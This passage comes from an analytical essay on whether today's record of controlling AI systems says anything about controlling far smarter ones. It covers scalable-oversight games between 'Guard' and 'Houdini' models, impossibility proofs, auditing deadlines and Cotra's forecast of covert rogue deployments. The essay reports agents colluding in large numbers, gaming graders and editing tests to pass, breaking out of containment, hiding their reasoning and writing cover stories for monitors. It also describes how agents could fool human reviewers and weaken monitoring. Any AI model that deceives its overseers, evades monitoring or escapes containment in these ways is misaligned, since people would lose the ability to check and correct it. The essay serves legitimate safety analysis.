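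Most of these difficulties arise because the company that makes a promise also decides whether it has kept it. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September 2026, outsiders would do part of the checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They must also form internal safety teams by the same date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

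It will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor by the first deadline, New Year's Day, but harder to tell whether the auditors are any good. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a reasonable standard for the company's own outside reviewers, who should have no financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income, and should be free to publish their criticisms. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays in a hurry, four weeks after the government announces a deadline, may not meet that standard. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due.

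The Accord is voluntary, so a developer could abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. Three bills before Congress would make it much harder to back out. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. A developer could still lobby to change such a law before it applied, but couldn't change it on its own.

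## Reasoning from today's record to far smarter systems

Outside auditors could make the record of today's systems more reliable, but Sutton and LeCun disagree about systems nobody has built yet. Anyone who uses the record to settle their dispute has to assume that whatever makes a system controllable now will still matter when it is far smarter than the people in charge of it. Both optimists who cite a safeguard that held and pessimists who cite the Hugging Face breach make this assumption.

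The assumption is weak because people can still check most of what today's systems do. METR's investigators could work out from the agents' messages roughly what the agents were trying to do, and METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what those models couldn't do. A much smarter system could produce plans or software that no person could evaluate, so success in controlling today's systems is little evidence that people could control that one.

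### How far a good record should move anyone

Simple arithmetic shows how much this weak step matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that controlling far smarter systems is feasible, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a good record with today's systems has a probability of 0.8 if control is feasible and 0.4 if it isn't. A good record then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, so this person should raise their probability that control is feasible from 50% to 67%.

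But that calculation takes for granted that the record bears on far smarter systems. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that it does, and that otherwise a good record has a probability of 0.5 whether or not control will be feasible later. The probability of a good record is then

if control is feasible: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575

if it is not: 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.475

The factor falls from 2 to 0.575/0.475, or about 1.2, and the person's probability rises only from 50% to 55%.

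The same discount applies to a bad record. At face value, a bad record has a probability of 0.2 if control is feasible and 0.6 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that control is feasible by a third. With the discount, those probabilities become 0.425 and 0.525, and the odds are multiplied by about 0.81. So a pessimist who dismisses two years of improving jailbreak defences as irrelevant to superintelligence can't treat the Hugging Face breach as proof that control is infeasible.

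| Chance that the record bears on far smarter systems | Probability that control is feasible, after a good record | The same, after a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 67% | 25% |
| 75% | 63% | 32% |
| 50% | 59% | 39% |
| 25% | 55% | 45% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

All the inputs are invented, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. Still, better tests of today's models would be of limited help. Even if the record were a perfect guide whenever it was relevant (probability 1 if control is feasible, 0 if it isn't), a 25% chance of relevance would limit the factor to 0.625/0.375, or 1.67. It would be more useful to find out whether the record is relevant, for example by measuring how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens.

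The figure of 0.5 is also questionable. If today's systems are easy to control whatever happens later, a good record might have a probability of 0.9 even if it is irrelevant. A good record would then raise the person's probability to only 53%, while a bad one would lower it to 36%, because failing at an easy task is more informative than succeeding at it. LeCun could reply that the failures came from carelessness, which people can correct, and that would raise the 36% figure.

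### Weaker models guarding stronger ones

Chess players have a standard way to describe a gap in ability. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the weaker player's chance of winning (ignoring draws):

P(weaker side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The chance is 50% with no gap, about 9% with a gap of 400 points, and about 1% with a gap of 800.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this to models that supervise other models. They set up games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get around it. They had many language models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role. Then they compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

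A 400-point gap in general ability doesn't necessarily give the Guard a 9% chance of winning, because general ability may help one role more than the other. Engels and colleagues assume that below some level of general ability a model can't play a game at all, and that above some higher level extra ability makes no difference, just as perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. Between those levels, they assume that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. They found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. In the four oversight games, the lines had very different slopes.

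| Game | What the Guard has to do | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success against a Houdini 400 points stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the killer among the players by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard (debaters gain almost nothing) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
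| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard (Houdini gains almost nothing) | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so Debate is less successful than it looks. The Elo formula gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning across a 400-point gap. The Wargames figure is close to this only by coincidence, because the 400 points here measure general ability rather than skill at the game.

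These percentages already include the benefit of a strategy that several developers hope to use, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every check has to succeed, so the success rate of the whole sequence is the product of the success rates of each check.

Whether a chain of checks helps depends on which side has the advantage when both have equal general ability. Suppose Guard and Houdini are then evenly matched, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. A single check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has a head start of 400 points in the game and the target is 800 points stronger in general ability, a single check again succeeds 9% of the time. Four checks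 across 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. The chain therefore helps where the task already favours the overseer, and developers can tilt the task that way, for example by making a model write short, simple programs that are easy to inspect.

A success rate of 33% would be very poor for a safety system. Engels and colleagues compare their results with American standards for aircraft, which allow fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and for nuclear reactors, which allow fewer than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. They also note that even a small risk adds up if developers take it repeatedly. If each new generation of models has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% after 6.6 generations. With a new generation every six months, that takes a little over three years,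 or about 34 years if the risk per generation is 1%.

These projections extend lines fitted to models that are now old, and the games are crude. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and the escape in Wargames was simulated, with another model deciding whether it had worked. In Backdoor Code, smarter Houdinis were better at producing a working flaw but no better at hiding one, so the game may make intelligence look more useful for deception than it was. Debate may instead make control look easier than it is, because it relies on the two debaters to oppose each other, which is a strong assumption after hundreds of OpenAI's agents conspired on a message board.

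The exact percentages probably won't hold for far smarter systems. A finding more likely to hold is that oversight depends on the task and on the gap in ability between overseer and system at least as much as on how smart the system is. Control could still work for much more capable systems if trustworthy overseers became more capable too.

### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Some researchers think they can settle the question without any record at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible because of the limits of computing itself. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. The new proof takes four steps:

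1. Suppose that somebody had written a checker that could always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program at all, and write a second one that runs it in isolation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if and only if the original program finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker can exist.

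To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. Under that assumption, no single algorithm could decide every case.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to work on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that engineers only need to understand the particular programs they build. A program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable. Similarly, no general procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could in principle design a very capable AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

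Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. The theorem doesn't establish that useful work requires lifting those restrictions. CSER replies that the problems people care about aren't arbitrary either.

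The theorem also sets a standard that nobody applies elsewhere, which is control in all circumstances. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca himself asked whether a human being can be controlled that completely. No one can be, yet banks still employ cashiers to handle money. His paper similarly concedes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof doesn't depend on intelligence. The harmful program in step 2 could be a few lines long, and the same limit applied to the computers of the 1950s, so the proof can't explain why people would be able to control today's systems but not much smarter ones. It does rule out a check that is guaranteed never to err. Alfonseca and colleagues write that approximate checks could reduce the error rate to any small positive number, but never to zero. How much that matters depends on how often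 people rely on the check. If a check makes an average of one error per million decisions, the chance of at least one error in a million independent decisions is about 63%.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that since people can't check arbitrary systems, people should build systems from parts already proved to behave well. One of their designs checks every output with a judge function and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation.

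But somebody has to write a judge function that is right about everything that matters. The guarantee also fails when developers run the model in a loop, as they do with every agent, because a judge function that checks each output separately doesn't check the combined effect of a long series of them. An agent may also never finish. Melo and colleagues would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes checking possible in theory, but in practice checking could still take too long to be feasible. A model that reads only 300 bits, less than a short text message, has 2^300 possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

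Two papers describe the remaining options more precisely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete (able to settle every case) and fast enough to use, all at once. Building inspectors work without completeness. They approve only designs whose strength they can calculate, so they reject some that would have stood. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise allows that people may be able to verify restricted systems, but not certify behaviour across open-ended use.

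The second paper also gives reasons to doubt that monitoring can be a substitute. It cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixed rules either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

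People may be able to keep control by building only systems they can check. Today's frontier models don't meet that standard, since nobody can prove much about a network that learned its behaviour from data. If checkable systems are much less useful, a developer that builds only those will lose customers to one that doesn't, so Sutton's premise about the lack of consensus applies here too.

### Would the next systems resemble the last?

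The best argument for relying on the record is that AI systems improve in small steps. If each model is only a little more capable than the one before, the old model's record is a good guide to the new one, and developers can see a safeguard weakening before it fails. Some steps are small, but not all of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff already used heavily in August. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

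Uncertainty also compounds over many small steps. If the record of one generation has a 90% chance of bearing on the next, and these chances are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of bearing on the tenth. Developers can avoid this compounding by making a new record for each generation, but that takes time. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report took six months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September, the company itself raised serious unresolved questions about AI that helps build more powerful successors. If AI research speeds up enough, developers will replace a model before they can finish a careful assessment of it.

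Optimists can answer that AI will speed up the assessments too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. But Platformer quotes the investigators as saying that they noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". If people can't check an AI overseer's work, they have little basis for relying on it to assess the next system.

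Copies of one model also can't be relied on to report each other. In an interview with Patel, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said that the agents barely thought about notifying people, and that the few that considered it all decided against it. Patel pointed out that the agents were the same model with nearly the same prompt, so when one joined a conspiracy, the others were likely to join too. In a human conspiracy of 700, somebody would probably have told the boss. Some agents risked failing their own task to find out something useful to the others, though Cotra said they did this only when the benefit to the group was large. Adding more AI overseers therefore helps much less if they are all copies of one model.

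Concealment is the most direct threat to continuity, because it makes the record look better than it is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques to keep up. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) reports his remark and says the technique he had in mind was interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model instead of its behaviour. Google DeepMind hopes to use interpretability to find differences between the reasoning a model writes down and its internal state. If that works, overseers will depend less on a model's willingness to write down what it is doing. But Hubinger was describing what auditors need, and it would be premature to count on interpretability to provide it.

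Optimists also have evidence from the jailbreak tests, which showed that models are harder to break when their developers spend more on defences. Nothing suggests that developers have reached the limit of what more spending can achieve, but they may not keep spending when rivals don't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) shows both possibilities within a fortnight in August. OpenAI slowed Astra, and a week later Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report.

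Customers can punish caution as well. When the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic early in 2026, it cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI had announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, and it may well, but other developers saw that refusing a customer can lose them business.

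These arguments favour expecting today's pattern to continue for the next model or two, but give much less reason to expect it to continue for the next ten. They also suggest that the pattern could break through concealment or cooperation among large numbers of agents, well before any single system is far smarter than people.

### Cotra's six months

Cotra has made the most specific forecast of such a break. In late August 2026 she wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She told Patel that this was quite likely "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture", and that she couldn't rule out that agents could already do it. Earlier in the year METR had thought it plausible that agents could start a small rogue deployment, but not a robust one.

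Cotra's argument doesn't depend on the agents becoming much smarter. She was most reassured by how little the July agents thought about people. They made almost no effort to deceive human overseers, and on 19 July they were so conspicuous on OpenAI's own cluster that they set off the alarm. But she thinks this was due to their circumstances, because the same models work as chatbots that discuss people's family troubles and so understand people well enough. If the agents had read that people, not an automated grader, would review their work, Cotra expects they would have tried as hard to fool people as they did to fool the grader, perhaps by reading the staff's Slack messages to see whether anyone had noticed. She doesn't think that would have been harder than what they did.

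This is a serious problem for extrapolating from the record, because behaviour can change sharply with no change in ability, and one sentence in a document might have been enough to change it. Cotra doesn't think the behaviour was limited to hacking tests. OpenAI described an agent that broke out of its containment during a biology task because a tool it needed was missing or broken, which suggests that impossible tasks were the main cause. The investigators couldn't test this because OpenAI had shut down the research model.

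Cotra describes several further steps between a rogue deployment and a takeover. The hidden agents would have to weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the company would have to keep handing over its research to AI until the agents in effect ran it. Each step is plausible, but the forecast for six months covers only the ability to start a rogue deployment.

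Platformer quotes her remark that the Hugging Face incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far the incident went toward a takeover, and is easy to misread as the probability of one. It rests largely on a comparison with the typical published case of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. The jump from one agent to 700 cooperating agents is striking, but two cases can't show whether the trend will continue.

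The six months run out at the end of February 2027, and the forecast will be hard to score. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by then, Cotra may have been wrong, the companies may have improved their security enough to prevent one, or the deployment may be well hidden. A control evaluation could give clearer evidence. Testers could build a replica of a company's computing systems, ask agents to set up a hidden deployment in it, and measure how long it survived.

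### The models that outsiders can't test

The public record also lags behind the systems developers have. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that developers have already trained systems far more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders know little about how these systems behave.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones reportedly sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while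 others want the companies to stop training new models.

If this is right, concealment is already a problem, and the published record is too favourable. But the report gives outsiders almost nothing to check. It omits how many tests the companies ran, which safeguards were on and how often containment failed. These details matter because a model that can escape one badly built sandbox poses a very different problem from one that can escape any sandbox. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who aren't worried. The two dozen people who know about the debate also didn't necessarily see a model escape.

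The companies' replies don't contradict the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only selected uses of them. This would make misuse by customers much harder, but it would do nothing to stop agents from attacking the company itself or, as in July, escaping from an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

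Mills writes that even these models have yet to far surpass people in virtually every field, so evidence about them should still count for less when applied to systems that do, though for more than evidence about older models. One researcher told her that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current methods would then "go out the window". Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction.

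### Whether the record bears on LeCun's designs

LeCun could object that all this evidence comes from language models and so doesn't apply to the systems he wants to build. He would be right about some of it. Jailbreaks get around refusals that developers train into models that generate text, and a system that plans by searching for the best sequence of actions might not have that weakness.

The system LeCun proposes might not write out its reasoning. He told Manyika that its search for plans should take place in an abstract mathematical space, not in language. Developers would then lose chain-of-thought monitoring, one of their better tools, unless they found a way to translate the system's plans into something people could follow. They would, however, have an explicit list of objectives to inspect, which today's models lack.

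Evidence about the people and safeguards around a system carries over much better. A planning system would still need a sandbox during testing, staff who respond to alerts, and a company willing to delay a launch. A reasonable estimate might be a 10% chance that the record on jailbreaks bears on LeCun's designs and a 60% chance that the record on developers' conduct does. With the earlier numbers, a good record would multiply the odds by about 1.1 for jailbreaks and 1.5 for conduct.

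The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach could carry over too, since those agents were looking for any way to get a high score and a planner also searches for ways to get one. LeCun's guardrail objectives can't exclude a danger that the system fails to predict. He told Manyika that he wants future systems to be curious, meaning that they take actions whose results they can't predict well in order to learn from them. That makes the limit more worrying, because guardrails are least reliable for such actions. Developers could forbid these actions outside a laboratory, but the system would then learn more slowly.

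He also expects the systems to plan at several levels, with the higher levels leaving out detail so that they can predict further ahead. A harm that depends on the missing detail wouldn't appear in the long-range plan. Lower levels might catch it in time, as a driver following a planned route still brakes for a child in the road, but they might catch it only after the system had committed to something it couldn't undo.
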